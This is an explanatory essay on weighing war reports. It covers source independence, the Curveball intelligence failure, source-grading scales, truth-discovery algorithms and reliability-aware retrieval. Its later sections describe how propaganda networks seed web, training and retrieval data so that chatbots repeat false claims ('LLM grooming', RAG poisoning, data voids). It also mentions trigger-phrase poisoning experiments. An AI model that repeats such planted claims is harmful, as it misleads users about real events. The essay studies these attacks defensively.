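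Very little dependence is enough. Karge shows that when the leader and voters are equally reliable, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the probability of copying. At the limit of one in six, that correlation is less than 0.03, which would be hard to notice when comparing any two voters.

People who never copy anyone can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who have no contact with one another err together if they rely on the same evidence, such as the same witness reports. An advertising campaign can have the same effect, according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). A shared method can too. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its walk, and one person who judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If the millions say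 male and the one person says female, a bystander has no reason to side with the millions. Likewise, if many reporters read the front line off the same online map, their number is no reason to believe them over one reporter who used a different, equally reliable method.

In the village, suppose that in 40% of the cases where there is no capture, a patrol drives through flying flags and leaves, and each onlooker has a 0.95 chance of reporting a capture, the same as if it were real. In the other 60%, nothing much happens and about 3% of onlookers report a capture. One onlooker's report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.375, the same as the ministry's. But reports from forty onlookers who have never spoken to each other have a combined ratio of only 2.5, and adding more onlookers could not raise it further. Their reports can rule out a quiet morning but can't distinguish a patrol from a capture.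 One resident who still sees soldiers at the crossroads the next day would be more useful than another thousand people who saw the flags.

Dependence between sources occasionally makes a majority more reliable, as with some forms of negative correlation, in which one source tends to be right when the other is wrong. Spokesmen for opposing armies usually mislead in opposite directions, so if both announce that a village has fallen, that is much better evidence than two statements from the same side.

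### Residents who heard it from one neighbour

The same test applies to witnesses. Suppose five residents tell a reporter that there was no capture. As before, each had a 0.80 probability of denying a capture if there was none and 0.15 if there was one. If each looked for herself, the probability of capture, given the five denials and the ministry's announcement, is about 0.06%. If only one looked and the other four are repeating what she told them, it is 31%, the same as if only she had spoken. If each of the other four was equally likely to have repeated her or to have looked for herself, it is about 7%.

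A reporter can find out whether residents' accounts are independent more easily than someone comparing web pages can. She can interview the residents separately and ask each one where they were standing and who else has described the morning to them. If her article then says only that "residents denied the capture", it omits that information, and an AI system reading it cannot tell whether five people saw what happened or one person did and four repeated the account.

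### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made this mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Americans knew him by the code name Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007), a research institute in Washington, gives his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

The Germans would not let the Americans question him. They passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" in a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources.

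In its 2005 report, the US commission that investigated the failure counted four sources. Curveball was one, and the other three had each supplied a single report. The DIA warned in May 2002 that one of those three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three took back his story in 2003. The commission also found that the daily briefings for senior officials had made a few sources look like many by repeating the same material under striking headlines.

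A hundred reports from one man can show whether his story is consistent, but not whether anyone else saw a factory. The apparent number of sources also made people less careful. The DIA office that distributed the reports left analysts to judge their credibility. A CIA division chief recalled that a foreign intelligence official told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the claim.

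Analysts who trusted Curveball noted that other information matched parts of his account. A sceptical CIA officer replied that the matches showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he might have learned some of the other details from public sources. Curveball would have got those details right whether or not Iraq was making weapons there, so the matches had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and were almost no evidence of weapons.

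After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and the CIA described them as probable germ-weapon plants. Curveball identified components in photographs that were similar to those he had described. His story had given analysts a reason to see the trailers as weapons plants, and the trailers then seemed to confirm his story. This is *circular reporting*, in which a claim returns to the people who already believe it and looks like new evidence. Inspectors later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

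Evidence from other sources eventually exposed Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts had known about the wall since 2001 and had speculated that Iraq put it up to deceive them. Curveball also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and then withdrew his reporting.

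The story may also have grown as it was retold. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior German intelligence officials say he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's account, in which he said he was at the site during a production run. The German officials had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, who in turn had an interest in blaming their source.

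### Tracing a source chain

Tracing a chain of reports means finding where a page got its main claim, then where that source got it, until you reach someone who witnessed the event or can find no earlier source. Algorithms can look for copying across thousands of pages, but a person can do much of this work by hand for a few dozen.

Tracing citations is the easiest way to start checking whether reports are independent. Many citations can't be traced, because the writer credits "media reports" or an unnamed official. Others form a loop, as when a ministry cites a foreign newspaper that had relied on the ministry. Two articles that each quote "a senior security source" may be quoting the same person.

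Shared wording can also show that reports have a common source. Two reporters who worked separately will both write "the village" and "soldiers", but they are unlikely to write the same unusual twelve-word sentence. Identical quotations may show only that both reporters attended the same press conference, in which case both articles depend on one speaker even if neither reporter copied the other. Rewriting and translation remove shared wording, though the order of the facts and the choice of details often survive.

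Shared errors are the best evidence of copying. Independent reporters can agree on a true detail because it is true, but they have no common reason to make the same odd mistake. Suppose the ministry misspells the village's name in a way that an independent writer would only once in 200 times, while a copyist would keep the error 80% of the time. The misspelling is then 160 times as likely from a copyist as from an independent writer, so finding it raises a 50% chance of copying to more than 99%. The correct spelling is weaker evidence against copying. An independent writer is about five times as likely as a copyist to produce it, so it lowers a 50% chance of copying to about 17%. Forged documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which also featured in the case for the 2003 war, mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A second account with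 the same wrong weekday would almost certainly have come from the same documents.

Timestamps can rule out copying, since a site cannot copy an article that has not been published yet. They can also rule out independent reporting, as when thirty sites publish within ten minutes of a news agency's alert and none of their reporters has had time to reach the scene. But a page may show the date of its last edit, and a time zone error can make a copy look older than the original.

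Finally, an AI system can check what each article adds. A street name, time or photograph missing from earlier versions suggests that the reporter gathered new information. It isn't proof, because liars add details too. Curveball's details were one reason analysts believed him.

In the village example, suppose tracing shows that 26 of the forty articles reuse the ministry's sentences, nine cite a news agency that had only the ministry's statement, three cite one another, and two contain their own reporting. That leaves three separate reports of a capture, including the ministry's. If the two reporters are as reliable as the ministry, the probability of capture after the resident's denial is 72%. If one of them turns out to have got her information from the army's press officer, her article no longer counts as a separate report, and the probability falls to 51%.

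Often no one can trace reports far enough back to tell whether they are independent, and the reader has to assume something. D'Ambrosio's program treated reports as independent until it had evidence that they weren't. For war news it is usually safer to assume the opposite, because few reporters can reach the place and most of the others are working from the same handful of statements. This assumption would waste excellent evidence if forty reporters really had been in the village square, but reporters who were there nearly always say so.

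## Estimating how reliable a source is

The village example used invented figures for how often the ministry and the resident would be right. In practice, someone has to estimate such figures from what each source has said before. Intelligence services have people grade sources, while computer scientists have written programs that infer the grades from the sources' claims.

### The Admiralty scale

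British naval intelligence developed the best-known grading system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. On this *Admiralty scale*, also called the NATO scale, an officer gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
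| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grades are separate because a source's track record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. An informer who has sold three false tips may be right about a tank column that a drone also filmed, and his report would then be an E1. Separate grades also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. If an officer marks a report "probably true" only because its source is usually reliable, a commander who sees B2 will mistake one reason to believe it for two.

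Officers find it hard to judge a source's reliability separately from a report's accuracy. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them a grade on one scale and asked how likely each grade on the other was. Only ten answered as if the letter and the number were independent, as the army's manual required. The others expected them to match, so that a C source would most likely come with a 3. In an earlier field exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, and 74% were B2, so a B2 grade gave a commander very little information.

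The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. One took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, and another took it to mean 80%. When one report had the better letter and another had the better number, they followed the number 72% of the time, and 78% of the time two weeks later. On average they gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report 38%. Relying on the number is sensible if "confirmed by other sources" means that somebody else saw the same thing. Samet asked how useful the grade would be if a few sources confirmed each other's highly improbable story, which is roughly what happened with Curveball.

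Later studies disagree about how much more the number counts than the letter. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) cites experiments in which officers cared more about content than source, and proposes a formal method that starts from the content and then adjusts for the source. But when Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, the letter and the number mostly counted about equally. The letter counted for more when the question was how "trustworthy" the information was. These results may differ from Samet's because his captains judged reports of an attack on a camp, whereas Kelly and colleagues showed people only the codes. The analysts answered much like the public, so training seems to have changed little.

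NATO's definitions of the grades are a bigger problem for a new witness. Under its 2003 standard, a source with no history gets an F, and information that contradicts earlier reports gets a 5. The resident's denial of the capture would therefore be graded F5. An officer who mistook forty copies of the ministry's announcement for confirmation by other sources could grade it B1.

### Inferring reliability from the claims

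Suppose several doctors have examined the same patients and disagree about them, and nobody knows the right diagnoses. If we knew the diagnoses, we could count each doctor's mistakes. If we knew how often each doctor makes each mistake, we could work out the most probable diagnoses. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once. Their method, *expectation-maximisation*, alternates between the two:

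1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as the truth, count how often each observer gave each answer when each possible answer was true. This gives every observer a table of error rates.
3. Use the error rates, and how common each answer is, to recalculate the probability of every possible answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

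Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. It always settles on an estimate, but the estimate can be wrong.

The error table suits war reporting because sources often err in one direction. For the ministry in the village example, the table would list the 95% for real captures and the 40% for false ones separately, while a single accuracy score would hide the difference.

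TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2008, applies a similar loop to websites. It gives each site one trust score, the average confidence of the facts it states. A fact's confidence is one minus the chance that every site stating it is wrong. If two sites each have a trust score of 0.9, that chance is 0.1 × 0.1, so the fact gets a confidence of 0.99. Similar facts also support each other, so a report of 125 dead raises the confidence of a report of 120. Because websites copy one another, Yin, Han and Yu added a factor that dampens the confidence scores, but it dampens all agreement equally, including agreement between two reporters who both went to look.

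Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied this approach to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Their software records facts from web pages in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". In the simplest version, every source starts with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates how probable each stated value is, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values, and repeats both steps.

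Programs that extract facts from pages introduce errors of their own. In an example from Dong and colleagues, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the eight pages and return 12 results for each nationality. The full version of Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates the programs' errors separately from the pages' errors. A chatbot that rates outlets by what it has read in them needs a similar correction, or it will count its own misreadings as the outlets' errors.

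Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages. They found almost no relationship between these scores and PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links to it. They checked by hand 100 randomly chosen websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. A careful local newspaper that few people link to could therefore score well for accuracy despite a low PageRank.

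But the researchers could check pages against Freebase, a large public database of facts. They labelled a page's value false if Freebase listed a different one. This works well for birthplaces, but in a war, the same method would label the first correct report of a town's fall false if the database still listed last month's front line.

### Two rounds by hand

The simple version of Dong and colleagues' loop is short enough to work through using the village as an example. In this invented case, the ministry says its army has taken the village, the bridge is still standing and the power is off. Two news sites copy all three claims. A local reporter says the army has not taken the village and the bridge is down, but agrees that the power is off. The resident agrees with the reporter about the village and the power and doesn't mention the bridge.

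| Source | Village taken? | Bridge standing? | Power off? | Accuracy at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% | 91% | 99.9% |
| News site 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% | 91% | 99.9% |
| News site 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Local reporter | No | No | Yes | 80% | 42% | 33% |
| Resident | No | – | Yes | 80% | 60% | 50% |

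The program starts each question at even odds. A source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Three sources say the army took the village and two say it didn't, which leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that it did. On the bridge, three sources agree and one disagrees, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. All five sources agree about the power, which gives 99.9%.

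The ministry's new accuracy is 91%, the average of the probabilities of its answers (80%, 94% and 99.9%). The reporter's is 42%, the average of 20%, 6% and 99.9%.

In round 2, the ministry and the two sites each multiply the odds by about 10.5 instead of 4. The program now puts the reporter's accuracy below 50%, so it treats his denial of the capture as slight evidence that it happened. The probability of capture rises from 80% to 99.9%, although nobody has reported anything new. The program rated three sources as accurate because they agreed, then used those ratings as a reason to believe them.

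If we remove the two copying sites and start again, the probability of capture is 20% after the first round and 5% after the second. The ministry ends with an accuracy of 43%, the reporter with 88% and the resident with 96%. So a government can raise its own score, and lower the score of anyone who contradicts it, by having a few sites repeat its statements.

One checked fact can also reverse the result. Suppose all five sources are still in the table, but a satellite image shows that the bridge is down, and we hold that answer fixed. The probability of capture is then 45% after two rounds and 4% after a third, because the ministry and both sites were wrong about the bridge and are now rated much less reliable. Dong and colleagues found something similar when they used Freebase to set the starting accuracies instead of giving every source 80%. With the same model, this change cut the error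 in the program's probabilities by about half.

### Detecting copies by program

Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava dealt with copying directly in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Their program compares sources in pairs and calculates how probable their agreements and disagreements would be if the sources were independent, and if one were copying the other. Shared mistakes, like the misspelled village name, are much better evidence of copying than shared right answers.

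Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one source copies the other, it takes 80% of its answers from that source and finds the rest itself.

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | 40 |
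| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is about as strong a sign of copying as twenty shared right answers. Giving mistakes this extra weight helps keep good sources from being wrongly treated as copies, because two careful newspapers that agree on hundreds of true facts will rarely share a mistake.

The calculation depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If there is only one, as when the question is whether an army took a village, independent sources will often make the same mistake, and the ratio for a shared error falls from 40 to about 4. Shared errors in casualty figures, unit numbers and times of day are much stronger evidence of copying, because each can be wrong in many ways.

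When one site has probably copied from another, the program gives the probable copier's answers less weight. If it calculates a 90% chance that a site copies 80% of its answers from another, it counts each of that site's answers that match the other's as 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28, of an independent report. To tell which site is the copier, it can check whether a site's accuracy on the shared answers differs noticeably from its accuracy on the rest.

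However, the program also has to work out which answers are wrong, so it estimates truth, accuracy and copying in the same loop. If forty sites repeat a ministry's lie and only one resident contradicts it, the program may start by treating the lie as true. Agreement about the lie then has a ratio of only 1.2, so the program misses the copying. It may still detect the copying from mistakes on other subjects, for example if all forty sites give the same wrong number for a regiment.

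Comparing forty sites with one another means checking 780 pairs, which a computer can do easily. In 2015, Dong and colleagues still considered copy detection an open problem for the billions of sources on the web, and left it out of Knowledge-Based Trust.

### Witnesses with no record

These programs calculate a source's accuracy as the average probability of its claims. If a source has made only one claim, its accuracy is the probability of that claim. If the resident had talked only about the village, her accuracy after the first round would have been 20%, because the program had already put the probability of capture at 80%. The program would have lowered her accuracy for disagreeing with the ministry about the capture, even though that was the question in dispute.

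Google's researchers had the same problem with small web pages. Almost three-quarters of the pages in their data yielded fewer than five facts each. One version of their program pooled small pages with others from the same website, and it could also ignore sources with too few facts to move their score from its starting value. Ignoring a page of film trivia does little harm, but a program that treated people the same way could drop the only witness to an event.

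Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a demonstration system called VERA, note that truth is hard to estimate in a crisis, when very few people can report at first. They suggest running several methods and combining the results, since no single method works best in every situation. This might correct errors peculiar to one program, but it would not help much in a case with forty copied reports and one witness, because most of these methods start from agreement between sources.

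Researchers may also fail to notice such errors. They test these programs on questions whose answers they already know, and *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a comparison of twelve methods, shows that the results can be biased when only a few answers are known. Early in a war, the known answers tend to be about things that are visible in satellite images or that both sides admit. A program could score well on those without being tested on what happened inside a prison.

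A better way to score a new witness is to start from the record of similar people. Suppose investigators have checked what 20 residents of occupied villages said about their own streets, and 16 were right. Another resident would then start at 80%. If one of her claims proves true, her score rises to 17 out of 21, or 81%. If it proves false, her score falls to 16 out of 21, or 76%. As investigators check more of her claims, her record gradually outweighs the group's.

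Choosing which group of witnesses to compare a source with is a judgement, and it can go badly wrong. It is reasonable to group a woman who watched soldiers from her window with other residents describing their own street. But if a party to the war chose her and put her on air, as Kuwait's supporters did with Nayirah, she belongs with other witnesses whom a party chose.

### Topic and interest

A source can be reliable on one subject and not on another. Suppose a ministry has made 1,000 statements that others could later check. Of these, 900 were about routine matters such as road closures and prisoner exchanges, and 98% were right. Another 90 were about ground won or lost, and 70% were right. The other ten were denials that its soldiers had killed civilians, and two were right. The ministry's overall accuracy is about 95%, so a program that gave it a single score would treat its next denial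 of a massacre as almost certainly true.

Scoring each topic separately would help, but accuracy can be a misleading score for denials. This ministry denied all ten accusations and was right about the two that were false. If eight had been false, the same behavior would have made it 80% accurate. The accuracy of a source that always denies depends only on how often its accusers are wrong. Because such a source denies true and false accusations alike, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should ignore it.

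To estimate how reliable a source is, an AI system should ask whether the source would have said something different if the facts had been different. A government ministry probably would when reporting a prisoner exchange, because families will soon know who came home. Its account of a massacre would probably stay the same whatever happened, especially if its army controls the site.

The same reasoning explains why people give extra weight to a *statement against interest*, a claim that harms the person who makes it. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony but allow some statements of this kind when the speaker can't testify, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Suppose the ministry in the village example publicly admits 20% of its failed attacks and wrongly reports a failure after 1% of its successful ones. Its admission of failure then has a likelihood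 ratio of 20 against capture, far stronger than the 2.375 in favour from its announcement of success. From even odds, the admission lowers the probability of capture to about 5%. A listener should therefore give much more weight to a spokesman's admissions of failure than to the same spokesman's claims of success. Dawid and Skene's error tables can represent this difference, which is lost when each source has a single trust score.

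In January 2020, a Ukrainian airliner crashed shortly after leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit it. Then Iran's armed forces admitted they had shot it down but said it was a mistake. The denials were weak evidence, since officials could be expected to make them whether or not they were true. The admission was very strong evidence that Iran had shot down the plane, because admitting it hurt Iran. The claim that it was a mistake served the armed forces' interest, so it needed separate support.

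The admission also came after foreign governments had said that a missile brought the plane down. By then, continued denial was damaging too. An admission is most informative when nobody else has the evidence to force it.

It can be hard to tell what a speaker's interests are. A captured soldier who accuses his own army on camera seems to be speaking against his interest, but he is speaking to please his captors. An official who admits to 60 deaths may be hiding 300, so the admission is good evidence that at least 60 people died but poor evidence of the total. A resident who criticises her own side's army is often more believable than one who criticises the enemy, unless she has a private quarrel with the local commander.

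### Reliability in retrieval for language models

Most retrieval systems rank documents mainly by how well they match the question. Several recent systems also use estimates of how reliable the documents are.

Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied the iterative method of truth discovery to retrieval. Their system puts a set of questions to many sources and compares the answers to estimate each source's reliability, without being given the correct answers. For a new question, it retrieves documents only from the most reliable and relevant sources. A language model draws an answer from each source, and the system chooses among the answers by a vote weighted by reliability. In tests built from public question-answering collections such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with sources of varying accuracy, the system did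 better than retrieval that ignored reliability.

*CrAM* (2025), by Deng and colleagues, works inside the language model. As a model produces each word, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each part of its input. CrAM finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers and reduces the attention they give to documents with low credibility scores. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it improved the performance of three open models by more than 20% when some of the documents contained misinformation. CrAM doesn't require retraining the model, but someone has to supply the credibility scores.

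A third system, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen and colleagues, 2025), protects against planted documents. It checks which of the retrieved documents contradict each other and keeps the largest group that do not, favoring documents ranked as more reliable. An attacker who can plant only one or two pages will usually fail. But in the village example, the largest consistent group would be the forty articles that carry the ministry's announcement, so the system would discard the interview with the resident.

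These results show that language models give better answers when they know which documents to trust. They are weaker evidence about war, because the questions in these collections have settled answers and the tests mostly place false documents among independent sources. Hwang and colleagues estimate reliability by cross-checking sources, so a network of copying sites could raise its own score, just as it did in the village table. None of these tests includes a witness who has spoken once and is right when most other documents are wrong.

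### Ratings of news outlets

A retrieval system can instead use scores from professional raters of news outlets. NewsGuard, an American company, has journalists score websites out of 100 on nine criteria. The criterion worth the most, at 22 points, is not repeatedly publishing false or seriously misleading content. Others include correcting errors, separating news from opinion and disclosing who owns the site. Media Bias/Fact Check, another American service, rates outlets separately for factual reporting and political bias.

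In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings of news site quality and found that they generally correlated strongly. They combined the ratings into scores for 11,520 websites. Some of the agreement may exist because raters use similar criteria or read each other's work.

Compared with scores a program infers from agreement, these ratings are harder to manipulate by publishing more copies, because a person looks at how the outlet works. They also cover far fewer sources. Google's program had enough facts to score 5.6 million websites, hundreds of times as many as Lin and colleagues' list covers. A Sudanese reporter's Telegram channel, or a local site that opened after the war began, may have no rating, and a system that treats unrated sources as unreliable will discount reports from many of the people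 closest to events.

An outlet's rating applies to its work as a whole, so a state news agency with a low score may still be right about which border crossing is open. A newspaper with a high score may accurately report that a ministry has denied a massacre, even if the denial is a lie. The newspaper's rating shows only that the ministry probably issued the denial. To judge whether the denial is true, an AI system needs to score the ministry's own record on such accusations.

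## Propaganda and missing coverage in what models retrieve

Knowing that a ministry has a poor record helps little if a search finds only the ministry's version. A government can cause this by publishing so much that its pages crowd out the rest, or by making claims about things nobody else has covered. Researchers disagree about how much each explains the propaganda in chatbots' answers. They have found chatbots repeating false or contested claims in 5% to about 70% of answers, depending on what they asked and what they counted.

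### How bulk publishing reaches a model

The best-known bulk publisher is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages and do no reporting of their own. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thinks the network publishes for search engines and AI models rather than for people.

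The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, used the term *LLM grooming* for publishing text in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a Russian audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The network has to get into the collections that developers use for training text. Common Crawl, one of the largest, is a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly two billion pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes its articles easier to collect by giving crawlers, the programs that collect pages, a directory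 of them.

Even if a single monthly release contained all 40,000, they would be only one page in 50,000. Other pages about the war as a whole would far outnumber them, but they could be most of the pages about an invented incident in a small town.

A page in Common Crawl's archive may never reach a model, because developers filter what they take from it. DFRLab tested this on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most pages of Glassbridge,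 a network that spreads Chinese state media, are blank in the archive because they load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but its test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Llama 3.1's training text ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. A model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence may also still call the article's claims false when a user asks about them. DFRLab cites experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. However, those experiments taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from teaching them a false account of a battle.

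Retrieval is easier to influence than training data, since a page only has to be in the search index and match the question better than competing pages. It is also easier to repair, because a developer can block a site from searches at once but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, uses the term *RAG poisoning* for planting pages that AI systems will retrieve. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from search results. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell a legal version of this service to brands that want to appear in chatbots' answers.

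### LLM grooming and data voids

A *data void* is a topic on which little trustworthy text exists, so a search returns whatever other text there is. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that use them.

If grooming works by volume, extra copies of a claim should make chatbots more likely to repeat it even on subjects that reporters have covered well. If data voids are the problem, volume matters much less. A single page can be enough to get a claim repeated when there is nothing else on the subject, but even a million pages may have no effect if there is good reporting.

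Two examples in Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) fit the data-void explanation better. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, describes asking leading chatbots about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which Russia has denied at great length. All except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces. But several chatbots also said that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 while training Ukrainians. Russian state media had circulated the story, and Denmark's military said it had no such instructor.

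Inventing a person, a document or a secret laboratory also creates a data void, because nobody else has had any reason to write about the subject. A denial can fill the void later if someone asks the right press office and publishes the reply where a search will find it.

AI systems can also miss coverage that people can find. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that about seven in ten major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. Newspapers want payment for their work, while state media rarely charge because they want readers. So even if a reporter has visited a village and disproved a ministry's claim about it, a chatbot may find only the claim.

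### NewsGuard's 33% and an audit's 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The figure spread widely and made LLM grooming, the practice of seeding the web with propaganda for models to pick up, look successful.

Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

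The citations depended heavily on what the researchers asked:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims matched to Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

On the same day, the same chatbots cited Pravda at a rate of 0% for the audit's broad prompts and 12.5% for its very specific ones. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask each type of question, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary user encounters Pravda.

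The choice of topics can't explain the whole gap with NewsGuard, though. Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, they would make up 13% of the answers to those prompts, far below NewsGuard's 33%.

Some of the rest probably comes from how NewsGuard worded its prompts. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post about this kind of research, says NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to be counted as repeating it. People do ask leading questions, so the results are still relevant, but mainly to users who already half believe the claim. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later audit left out, including Meta's and You.com's, which both repeated the Hansen story.

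The scoring is in dispute too. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation, whereas Sadeghi writes that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact". NewsGuard has not published its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, so outsiders can't check the scoring.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found similar differences between topics. Almost a fifth of the answers it collected from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The Insider puts the figure at 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, and at 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees. Leading questions also raised the rate.

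An average over several chatbots hides how much they differ. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot gave nearly all of the answers that cited Pravda, which would be close to a third of its 104 answers. Most answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim said it was unverified or linked it to disinformation. About ten instead presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which would lead readers to think that two newsrooms disagreed.

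Alyukov and colleagues conclude that missing coverage explains their results better than grooming does. They also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda translates everything it can find. But an indiscriminate network will still fill some voids without targeting them. The two explanations are also compatible, because a publisher's grooming is most likely to work where there is a data void. The evidence on citations is good, but counting citations cannot detect a model that learned a claim in training and repeats it without a link.

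### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked documents show that at least one Russian contractor takes chatbots into account in its planning. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal files from the Social Design Agency, dated 2023 to 2026. The company is under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation campaigns. The Ukrainian site InternetUA summarized Bloomberg's investigation in June 2026.

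The agency wanted to build reference sites that looked like Wikipedia. One, for Armenia, was to carry misleading material about politicians, including the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. For Germany, the agency planned about 200,000 web pages, with hundreds of edits a month to push its chosen narratives in search results and AI systems. It also planned fake research institutes. One, whose name translates as the World Centre for Strategic Studies, rewrote papers by respected Western institutes and added conclusions that suited the Kremlin.

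Rewritten research of this kind would be hard to catch by tracing shared wording, since most of the content comes from a reputable source. Misleading reference pages may do more harm than fake news stories, because a chatbot searching for background on a politician or a town is likely to select a page that resembles an encyclopedia entry, and few newspapers write about either in that form.

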